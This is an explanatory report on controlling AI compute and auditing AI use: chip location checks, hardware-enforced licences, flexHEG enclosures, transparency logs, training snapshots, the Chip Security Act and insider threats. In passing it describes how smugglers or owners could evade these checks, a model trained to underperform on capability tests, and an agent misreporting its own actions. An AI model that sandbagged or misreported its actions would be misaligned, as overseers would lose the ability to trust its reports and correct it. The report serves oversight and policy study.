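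A chip's location is an obvious ground for refusing to renew its licence. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how to check a chip's location using "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with its private key, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the signal has made the trip in both directions, so the distance d to the chip is at most

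d ≤ 200 × t / 2 km.

A reply after 20 ms means the chip is within 2,000 km of the landmark. It could be much closer, because network traffic, indirect cable routes and the signing itself all add delay. The landmark can repeat the challenge and keep the fastest reply, but this can only prove that the chip is within a certain distance. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved.

Whether a 2,000 km radius is precise enough depends on which countries fall within it. Around Kuala Lumpur, a circle of that radius reaches the Chinese island of Hainan, so a 20 ms reply to a landmark there wouldn't quite rule out China. A 5 ms reply would, because it limits the distance to 500 km. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, since the chip must lie inside all of their circles. Chips near borders remain hard to place, since even a 1 ms reply to a landmark in Singapore could come from Malaysia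 or Indonesia.

Forwarding the challenge to a distant chip doesn't help a smuggler, because the extra journey takes time. A radio link would help a little, since its signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the distance limit for a 20 ms round trip to 3,000 km. Ansari regards special infrastructure for fooling the checks on a large scale as a theoretical concern. A smuggler who had physically extracted the chip's private key could do better by using the key on a computer next to the landmark to answer in the chip's place.

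Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari calls the most detailed, estimate that the several dozen landmarks needed for location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The checks can work in software on chips that already have keys, and Transformer reports successful demonstrations on the H100.

A location check alone does not stop a smuggled chip from running, and a chip that fails to respond is only a reason to send an inspector. If the licence issuer required a recent location check before each renewal, a chip moved to a forbidden country would stop working within 30 days. So would a chip whose owner kept it off the network to avoid the landmarks.

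### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A licence circuit can count operations but can't determine what they are for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could enforce more detailed rules. It is a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip, its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt them, sign statements about them or block them.

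If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system erases the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the statements. It can also be set to blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Harrow could use such a device to keep its weights from leaking, by encrypting Harrow 2.1 so that only the enclosure at the hospital could decrypt it. The weights could leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, so a thief would find nothing usable on the hospital's disks. This would close the gap that a single machine without a check opens in premise 3, as long as every machine that ever holds the decrypted weights is a working flexHEG, including the machines Harrow used for training.

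Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages and combine their records. A company could prove that it trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact number. The devices might also test a model during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

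To keep the rules current, each guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless it regularly installs a firmware update, for example every three months. Each update would extend the chip's permission to run, like a three-month licence, and could also change the rules.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules. They want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it, and they want the enclosure to resist attacks by governments. Ansari adds that the published work doesn't yet address how much the AI chip would slow down if a second processor handled all its traffic.

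### What is ready and what isn't

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to being ready for use. Some are listed more than once because a simple version is ready but a stronger one isn't.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing and usage records; detecting AI training at cooperative cloud providers; rough power monitoring; analysing trade data; physical inspections; refusing service to cloud customers; export controls; licensing rules based on companies' own reports |
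| Near term (engineering, but no basic research) | Detecting AI training that customers try to hide; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; a chip registry; attestation with existing commercial hardware; limiting cluster size from outside the chips; controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip; attesting what a protected computation did; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEG records; attestation that withstands attacks by states; off-switches; remote disabling; licences enforced by hardware |
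| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval; limits on communication built into the chips |

None of the mechanisms in the top row makes a chip refuse to run. They monitor chips from outside or rely on a cloud company, an inspector or a customs officer to act. Nearly all the mechanisms that would satisfy premise 3 on a hostile owner's machine are in the bottom two rows.

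The mechanisms that are ready to use also work best when nobody tries to defeat them. Programs that monitor power and network use have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Proof of training could withstand some dishonesty. A developer would save copies of the weights during training and record the data used between them, and an inspector would rerun a few parts of the training to check whether the results matched. The protocols are still at an early stage.

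Ansari based the ratings on published descriptions and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed, so a company with unpublished prototypes could be further along than the ratings indicate.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States is close to requiring location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and representatives including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a matching House bill. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an earlier version would have let the government consider further features, such as throttling a chip's performance, and mandate them within two years.

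The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, the committee's version didn't require companies to add tracking technology or a remote off-switch. Existing security practices could count as compliance, and the Commerce Department could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness. Yet the bill requires location verification, according to a congressional press release summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

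These accounts are compatible if companies must verify where their chips are but may choose the method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists three methods that the draft allowed: inspecting the buildings, obtaining written assurances from companies, or having the chip signal its location when it comes online. A smuggler could fake a written assurance far more easily than a signed reply that must arrive within 5 ms.

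The Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include the act in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring could be much weaker than a timed challenge, so the act's effect would depend heavily on the rules the department writes.

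The same package includes two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

Even perfect location checks would miss Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, because the chips stay in a permitted country, such as Malaysia, while the customer works from China. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate that such rentals supply 24% of China's AI computing power. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 requires overseas companies to get a licence before leasing significant computing power to Chinese customers. Enforcing the rule requires identifying the customer, which no signal from the chip can do.

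### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers install to monitor their GPUs. It estimates the GPUs' locations from the chips' own data and from network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records will be available for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

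The tool is a good way for an honest company to prove where its chips are, but it is less useful against smugglers, who can remove it or never install it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch as saying that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the server maker Gigabyte said that servers with Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia. If that customer had been using the software, its chips would have disappeared from the records, and an auditor would at least have known where to look.

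The announcement weakens the industry's case that tracking is impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Newsroom America notes that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the act, objects that companies can't oppose deployment while demanding proof from worldwide deployment. That is fair, but the industry is right that a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how well the checks would work against a smuggling network.

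### The dispute over remote disabling

In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to track AI chips and stop them from booting without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking requirement. As Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, it would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster now plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

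Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). This is an argument against Foster's plan but has little force against the act, since a chip can sign a location challenge without giving anyone control over the chip.

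China objects to tracking as well. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials warned Nvidia against adding tracking features to its chips and against "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Nvidia therefore had a commercial reason to oppose both ideas while it still hoped to sell advanced chips in China. That reason has weakened. By December 2026 the company was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, although Eastland notes that it had just earned $2.4 billion in three months from less advanced chips in the region.

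### Chips that never ask for a licence

Chips already in use have no licence circuits. Rules can still apply to their owners. The November rule, for example, gives companies that already lease to Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence or drop those customers. Location software can also work on older chips that have keys, but an offline licence that withstands a hostile owner needs new hardware. Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, estimate 18 months to four years of development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. If work began in December 2026, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

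Old chips probably matter less every year for training leading models, which requires the newest ones. Supporters can use this to defend licensing, but it probably doesn't hold for running finished models. A compressed copy of a model as small as Harrow 2.1 takes a few gigabytes and runs on a laptop, which no licensing scheme for data-centre chips would cover. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the most advanced AI.

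A country can also make its own chips without the circuits. Three companies, led by Taiwan's TSMC, dominate production of the most advanced chips, so a few governments could currently require licences for almost all of them. Assessments of how soon China might catch up differ widely. Some sources that Ansari reviews place it generations behind in key equipment, while another describes Chinese chips approaching recent Western designs. Licences could speed up China's progress. One game-theoretic study found that overly strict export controls can backfire by encouraging a rival to innovate, and needing a foreign signature every month to keep a chip running gives buyers a reason to prefer domestic ones.

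The usual reply is to act while chip production is still concentrated. Rival states might also accept the same hardware under a treaty, and flexHEGs are meant for this purpose. Each state would still have to convince the other that it had no hidden stock of ordinary chips. Those chips could be spread across several sites, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents at normal internet speeds.

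### A switch that attackers could seize

Nvidia's warning applies most strongly to chips that shut down on a remote command. Anyone who stole the key used to sign that command could turn off thousands of hospitals' chips within minutes.

Offline licences don't have such a command. A thief who stole the issuer's key could use it to keep banned chips running but not to stop approved ones. An attacker could stop those only by blocking renewals until their licences expired. If the hospital renews ten days early, it would have ten days to notice the problem and get a licence by another route. Splitting the signing key among several holders would also make it harder to steal.

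The forced updates in a flexHEG are riskier, because a stolen firmware key could turn the guarantee processor into the kind of backdoor that Nvidia describes. Publishing the design would address Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors and let outsiders look for mistakes, but it would not protect against a stolen key. Mistakes are harder to repair in a licence circuit than in software.

Owners may attack the switch as well. Ansari expects most companies to look for flaws in the firmware or the licence logic, which good engineering can largely prevent. A government laboratory could cut into a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips would be too expensive. Governments are more likely to introduce a weakness during design or manufacturing, which would affect every chip in a production run.

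### Who signs the licences

An issuer that can refuse to renew a chip's licence can shut down computers in another country without sending anyone there. If the issuer were an American agency, a hospital in Malaysia could lose the use of its GPU over an unrelated trade dispute. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political and expects many states to find such power unacceptable. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters often cite as a model, inspects nuclear plants with the consent of their governments and cannot switch them off. A corrupt official could also sell renewals or deny them to critics, much as Carlson feared governments would do with licences of any kind.

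One remedy is to make several governments approve each licence. But because a chip stops when its licence runs out, a government can help shut it down simply by not signing. Suppose five governments share the decision:

| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 |

If all five governments must sign, any one of them can stop a dangerous computation, but it can also turn off the others' chips. Requiring only one signature prevents governments from cutting off their rivals, but lets a single government keep a banned chip running. A majority is the natural compromise, though a small country may not trust a majority made up of its competitors.

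Another remedy, which Petrie and colleagues include, is to require licences only for very large computations. The hospital's GPU could then draft letters indefinitely without a licence, while a company that wanted to train a leading model on 100,000 chips would need one. The chips would have to recognise when they were part of a larger job, even if the company had divided it into pieces that looked small. A simple licence circuit can't do that, so this option has to wait until something like a flexHEG is available.

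## Recording which components were used

Gates and licences sometimes fail. Whether anyone finds out then depends on premise 4, that the record of use is complete, unaltered and read. Suppose a discharge letter leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy and a pharmacist notices three weeks later. By then the hospital has replaced Harrow 2.1 and restarted the server, so only the log can still show which model wrote the letter and which other letters it wrote.

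### What an entry should contain

An investigator needs at least six facts about each use: the component, the machine, who requested it, who approved it, the time and the purpose. The entry for the faulty letter might look like this:

| Field | Entry 48,213 |
|---|---|
| Component | Harrow 2.1, manifest hash 9f3c…07e1; system prompt hash 51ad…b8c2 |
| Machine | GPU 4417, with the hash of its latest attestation report |
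| Requester | Dr Brandt, through the letter agent started at 9.02 |
| Approver | M. Osei, who put Harrow 2.1 on the hospital's allow-list |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 09:14:07 UTC |
| Purpose | Discharge letter, case reference c77e…4d19 |
| Previous entry | Hash of entry 48,212 |
| Signature | Made with the gate's private key |

The entry records the system prompt and the agent as well as the weights and the doctor, because an edited prompt or hidden instruction could have caused the omission. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that an agent's record also link the request to the agent's permissions, the policy that applied, the tool it called and the data it touched.

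The gate should write the entry, because an agent could misreport its own actions. NIST's tenets likewise place the record outside the agent's control. The purpose field is the least reliable, because the gate can only record what the requester claims.

If the case reference is a six-digit patient number, hashing it doesn't hide it, because a computer can quickly hash all million possibilities and look for the match. The hospital can join the number to a long random value before hashing, and keep both in an ordinary database. If it later has to delete the patient's details, it erases them and the random value from that database. The log stays intact, and the hash left in it can't be used to identify the patient.

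### Linking the entries

An administrator who wants to protect a colleague could open the log and change "Harrow 2.1" to something else. To expose such edits, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁).

Each log entry stores a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 48,213, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 48,214. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces this method to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

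The chain alone isn't enough, because an administrator with full control of the log can recompute every later hash. If the gate signs the entries, the administrator would also need its key, but may well have it. The remedy is for someone else to keep a recent hash. If the hospital sends the latest one to Harrow every evening, nobody at the hospital can rewrite that day's entries afterwards without creating a mismatch. This exposes tampering but doesn't prevent it, so an administrator could still delete the whole log, and could alter entries made since the last hash was sent without being detected.

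### Checking one entry among a million

To check an old entry against the latest hash in a chain, the pharmacist's lawyer would need everything that came after it. A tree of hashes makes this much quicker. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define such a tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs issue to websites. With four entries, the operator first hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then combines the hashes in pairs:

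g = H(a ‖ b), h = H(c ‖ d), root = H(g ‖ h).

Someone who has the fourth entry and the root can compute d from the entry. The operator then supplies c and g. The checker combines c with d to get h, combines g with h, and compares the result with the root. (The full rules put a different byte in front of entries and pairs before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.)

Each extra layer doubles the number of entries but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty layers hold 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. With 32-byte hashes, the size that Go (2019), a programming language project, uses in its log of software packages, a proof takes

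20 × 32 = 640 bytes.

A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A second kind of proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. If yesterday's tree had the four entries above and today's has seven, the operator supplies a single hash covering the three new entries. Combining yesterday's root with that hash must give today's root. For a log of about a million entries, such a proof contains at most 21 hashes.

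### Two versions of the same log

The operator signs each new root. According to transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, this commits the operator to that version and means it cannot deny misbehaviour. But a dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the hospital one that contains entry 48,213 and the regulator one that omits it. Each tree would pass every check described so far. Laurie and colleagues concede that a log can evade auditing in this way, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

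Outside monitors can catch an operator that shows them conflicting logs by comparing the signed roots they receive. Each monitor regularly downloads all new entries, recomputes the root and checks that it extends the previous one. Suppose the hospital's monitor and the regulator's each hold a signed root for 50,000 entries. If the roots differ, the two signatures prove that the operator cheated. If one monitor has a root for 50,000 entries and the other for 51,000, they can ask the operator for a proof that the second extends the first. The operator won't be able to produce one if the logs conflict.

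This only works if the monitors compare their roots, and the designers of Certificate Transparency left the method for later. *NovaFabric* adopts a solution by Syta and others in which independent witnesses sign each root before anyone relies on it. A witness refuses to sign a root that conflicts with one it signed earlier. If the hospital and the regulator each require signatures from three of five witnesses, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both.

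### Carlson's "hack-free" ledger

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* calls a distributed ledger "inherently a low-cost, redundant, decentralized, hack-free audit trail". The ledger is redundant because an attacker who changes one copy leaves the others intact. But it isn't "hack-free", because if enough members collude, or lose their keys to the same attacker, they can agree on a false history. Carlson elsewhere suggests calculating the probability that someone hacks a blockchain, which implies that it isn't zero.

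A ledger also doesn't protect against attacks that happen before an entry reaches it. If a thief uses M. Osei's login to approve a poisoned model, every member will store a correctly signed approval. Roscoe (2026) argues in *Digital Civilisation Manifesto* that a blockchain will admit no record that breaks its rules. The members can enforce rules about signatures and missing fields, but they can't see which model is running in the hospital's basement.

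Carlson also wants a ledger to replace the certificate authority, but somebody would still have to check applicants. If the ledger's members check them and vote, the members are acting as a certificate authority run by a committee. A committee is harder to bribe than one clerk, but good forgeries might fool either.

With Certificate Transparency, authorities still issue certificates, but the certificates are recorded in public logs. The logs can't prevent an authority from wrongly issuing a certificate in Harrow's name, but Harrow can watch them for certificates it never ordered and ask the authority to revoke them. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, so it is a much better-tested answer to Carlson's worry about forgery and bribery than a ledger would be.

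### Choosing between a ledger and a transparency log

| | Transparency log | Distributed ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be trusted | The operator to accept entries and stay online; monitors or witnesses to expose changes | Enough of the members not to collude |
| Cost | One operator's servers, plus the monitors | Many members each store and check every entry |
| Speed | The operator can accept an entry at once | Members must agree first |
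| Privacy | The operator can limit who reads it, but secrecy leaves fewer monitors | Every member with a full copy can read it |
| Withdrawing a bad entry | Add a later entry that cancels it | The same, unless members agree to rewrite history |

Keeping many copies can take far more storage and communication than keeping one. If an industry makes a million one-kilobyte entries a day, one copy grows by a gigabyte a day. Fifty members with full copies would store a total of 50 gigabytes a day, and would also have to exchange messages to agree on every batch. Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain* mentions that blockchains place high demands on networks. It also quotes Yaga, of NIST, who rejects the idea that blockchains remove the need for trust. "You do need trust", he says, though not in a third party such as a bank.

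NIST's *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2018) includes a flowchart for deciding whether a blockchain is useful. Under its criteria, several parties should need to write to one shared, consistent record, its entries should never change, and it should contain no sensitive identifiers. The parties should also want a tamper-proof history and have trouble agreeing on who should control the record. If any of these conditions isn't met, a database or another simpler tool will probably do.

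The hospital's own log does not meet this test for using a ledger, because the hospital can run the log itself. A transparency log with a few outside witnesses gives the hospital nearly everything it needs. A record shared by two rival governments might meet the test, since neither would want the other to operate it. But each government could instead run a witness for a log kept by a neutral body, and the witnesses would expose any rewriting. A ledger's remaining advantage is that no single operator could refuse an entry or shut down the record. Names and patient details would have to stay off the ledger in any case.

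### Use that nobody logged

If someone steals the decrypted weights of Harrow 2.1 and runs them on a private server, no gate records the run. The log remains consistent even though the run is missing, and a ledger with a thousand members would not contain it either.

An inspector can find missing records by comparing the GPU-hours a company has recorded with the total its chips could have supplied. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. A company with 1,000 GPUs has 720,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If its records cover only 650,000, it has to show that the chips were idle for the other 70,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version in which a company that claims its chips ran almost continuously has to disclose every job to account for them. The inspector has to know how many chips the company has, so this method misses work done on hidden chips.

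Sensors outside the chips could supply evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used 23.4 hours of recordings of the electric current flowing into a GPU. A program learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or answering requests, then flagged anything else. It caught at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the owner secretly trains a model while the program is learning, the program can learn to treat training as normal and fail to flag it later.

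Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world and hashing all the traffic. An auditor could then pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with probability

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%.

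The auditor doesn't see the data, which goes to a protected facility for checking. So far this is only a specification, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps wouldn't stop a secret job, but they would make it hard to get the results out unnoticed, as long as guards or cameras ensured that no other cable left the building.

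### False entries

A log also preserves false entries. If the hosting company controls the gate, it can run a cheaper model, write "Harrow 2.1" in the component field and sign the entry. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) notes that one system for recording program runs on a blockchain leaves open the problem of defending against a dishonest provider.

The hospital could test an entry by running the same model on the same input and comparing the outputs. This has long been difficult because GPUs add numbers in different orders, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that nearly all of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs with the same type of GPU, software and settings matched bit for bit, except in a few routines where the order of addition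 depends on chance timing. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and used it to run a complete four-billion-weight model. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also addresses how an auditor can reproduce GPU results on an ordinary processor.

For such a check, the sample entry above would also need to record the software versions, the hardware setup and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU handled at once. Recording the batch size adds one number for each pass through the model. A different batch size usually changes the rounding, so a company that secretly added requests to a batch would risk exposure. The auditor also needs the input, which for the hospital is a patient's record.

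*EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on this principle. The service attaches to each answer a cryptographic receipt and a pointer to a stored record that others can use to rerun the request. The paper claims a negligible loss of speed, though the service's developers have an interest in reporting good performance.

A successful rerun shows that Harrow 2.1 would have produced this letter from this input, but not that Dr Brandt asked for the letter or that M. Osei approved the model.

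### Records nobody reads

If the hospital logs 5,000 uses a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read each entry, reading them all takes almost 42 hours. Software therefore has to do most of the checking. It can flag an unlisted model hash, an entry without an approver, or a GPU identifier that appears in two places. The hospital still needs to assign someone to review the few dozen flagged entries.

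Certificate Transparency benefits from every company having a reason to look for certificates in its own name, and an AI log needs readers with a similar stake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes giving each kind of reader a different view. Auditors would see model and policy versions and any overrides, while people affected by an action would see the action, its stated basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy. A patient who could see that an AI had drafted a letter about her might notice that it omitted her allergy sooner than an auditor would.

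### Snapshots of a training run

Everything so far concerns finished models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a log for training, so that governments can check whether anyone has trained a large model against agreed rules. It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory to storage that the developer controls.
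2. The firmware hashes the copy and saves the hash where the developer can't alter it, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript that leads to them. The two sides check the transcript together without revealing it to the inspectors, who then learn whether the run broke the rules.

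Chips have to record their weights at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The weights from one chip can be enough to expose a training run that used hundreds, since those weights depend on the entire training process. It would be very hard to invent an innocent run that produced the same millions of numbers.

Inspectors therefore need to find only one of the chips involved. Suppose a company owns 100,000 Nvidia H100s and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ operations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has about a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.00314 × 0.95 chance of holding evidence, and a 90% chance of catching the company requires

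ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 771

inspections over the year. A run of about 10²⁶ operations would need only 60, but one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, would need around 24,000. The guarantee covers runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because snapshots from before the limit prove nothing. For ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimates 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

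Shavit's plan would not cover some chips. Many older ones lack the necessary security features, and Shavit would exempt others for now because the firmware can't reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling. The plan also assumes that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector can see. The device that Chuang and colleagues placed between a processor and its memory is a worrying counterexample, since an owner might remove it before the inspection. They attacked ordinary processors rather than AI chips, but the attack is still relevant because Shavit suggests using an ordinary processor to manage the logging when an AI chip lacks the right hardware.

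Researchers have since made more progress on checking transcripts than on the snapshots, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put one to five years away. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tested ways to prove which data went into a model. In one, the developer commits in advance to the random starting number of the training run. Another relies on a model temporarily doing unusually well on examples it has just seen, which lets an inspector test whether the claimed data was used at that point in training. The methods caught a wide variety of fakes, including every attack known from earlier research on such proofs.

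*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies a related idea to companies that fine-tune a model for a customer. The company records hashes as it works, and the customer recomputes selected blocks of the job inside protected hardware. The check has to tolerate small numerical differences, so it might miss small dishonest changes. Cankaya's exact method would remove this risk, but its experiments cover only finished models answering requests.

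### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to trace risks and monitor how the system operates. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. A tool that only drafts letters may fall outside the category. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

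These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those two, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act's most specific logging rules are for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't list the fields that other high-risk systems must log, and it doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses for any high-risk system. A hospital could comply with an ordinary file that its administrator can edit, and could delete a seven-month-old record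 before anyone discovers an error in it.

Even a complete log may not settle who must pay for the harm. Otsuka and colleagues point out that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority it was given. A court could find the names of Dr Brandt, M. Osei and Harrow in entry 48,213, but it would still have to decide which of them was liable.

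## Insiders who impersonate others or misuse their own access

Suppose Harrow's log shows that Ines approved a poisoned version of the model, and her signature is valid. A colleague may have borrowed her security key, a criminal may have threatened her, or she may have taken a bribe. The log entry would look the same in each case. If someone else used the key, premise 1 is false, because the approver wasn't the person the key identified. If Ines approved the model herself, premise 5 fails, because it requires people with valid credentials to use them only as authorised.

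Ines is an insider, meaning a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the systems the checks protect. Some attackers are insiders, and others only need to impersonate one.

### The sabotage row in Carlson's table

*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* matches each way that AI could become dangerous with the axioms that would help. It divides sabotage into three kinds:

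| Kind of sabotage | Axioms that would help |
|---|---|
| Impersonation, for example by a hacker, programmer, tester or janitor | Identity checks |
| AI software that hides a person's identity | Identity checks |
| Sabotage by someone with access | Ethics, morality, control structure, ID codes, configuration item, smart contracts, decentralised applications, audit trail, social ostracism |

Carlson lists nine of her twelve axioms as defences against someone with access, but leaves out identity checks. She thereby concedes that identity checks solve only half of the problem. A good one stops a janitor from logging in as a programmer, but not a programmer from logging in under her own name and misusing her access. Carlson also leaves out licences, presumably because the saboteur already has permission to be there.

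Several of the nine remedies would come too late to prevent the sabotage. The audit trail and ID codes help investigators trace what happened, and social ostracism punishes the culprit. The axioms on ethics, morality and control structure would have the AI refuse a harmful order, but this works only if someone has already solved a much harder problem.

The remaining three (configuration items, smart contracts and decentralised applications) could prevent sabotage by ensuring that no one person can make the decision alone. Carlson compares decentralised applications to a rule that nobody holds all the nuclear launch codes. But a contract that requires five approvals is useless if one person can pose as all five approvers, so these remedies also depend on identity checks. Carlson seems to recognise this elsewhere, listing digital identity alongside smart contracts, decentralised applications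 and ostracism as remedies for an AI developer breaking a contract.

### Five ways a valid identity can mislead

A credential can pass every check and still mislead because:

- its owner lent it to someone;
- someone obtained it under a false name;
- someone forged it with a stolen signing key;
- someone bribed or threatened its owner;
- its owner misused it.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with two start-ups in China. He later had someone scan his office badge while he was abroad.

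### Ding's files

*United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), the US Department of Justice's original indictment, describes Google's checks. Employees needed two-factor authentication for their work accounts, and every device had to authenticate before it could join the network. Google also restricted sensitive files to people whose jobs required them.

Ding passed all of these checks honestly. He was who he claimed to be, he was using a laptop Google had given him, and his work on software for AI chips entitled him to read the files, though not to keep them. Google's access rules controlled whether he could open a document but not what he did with it afterwards.

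Google also monitored and logged some data transfers. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from the files into Apple's Notes application, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He uploaded more than 500 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023. The evidence at his trial covered more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

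To spot the copies, a monitoring program would have had to compare their contents with the originals, since the hashes would differ.

### Ding's badge

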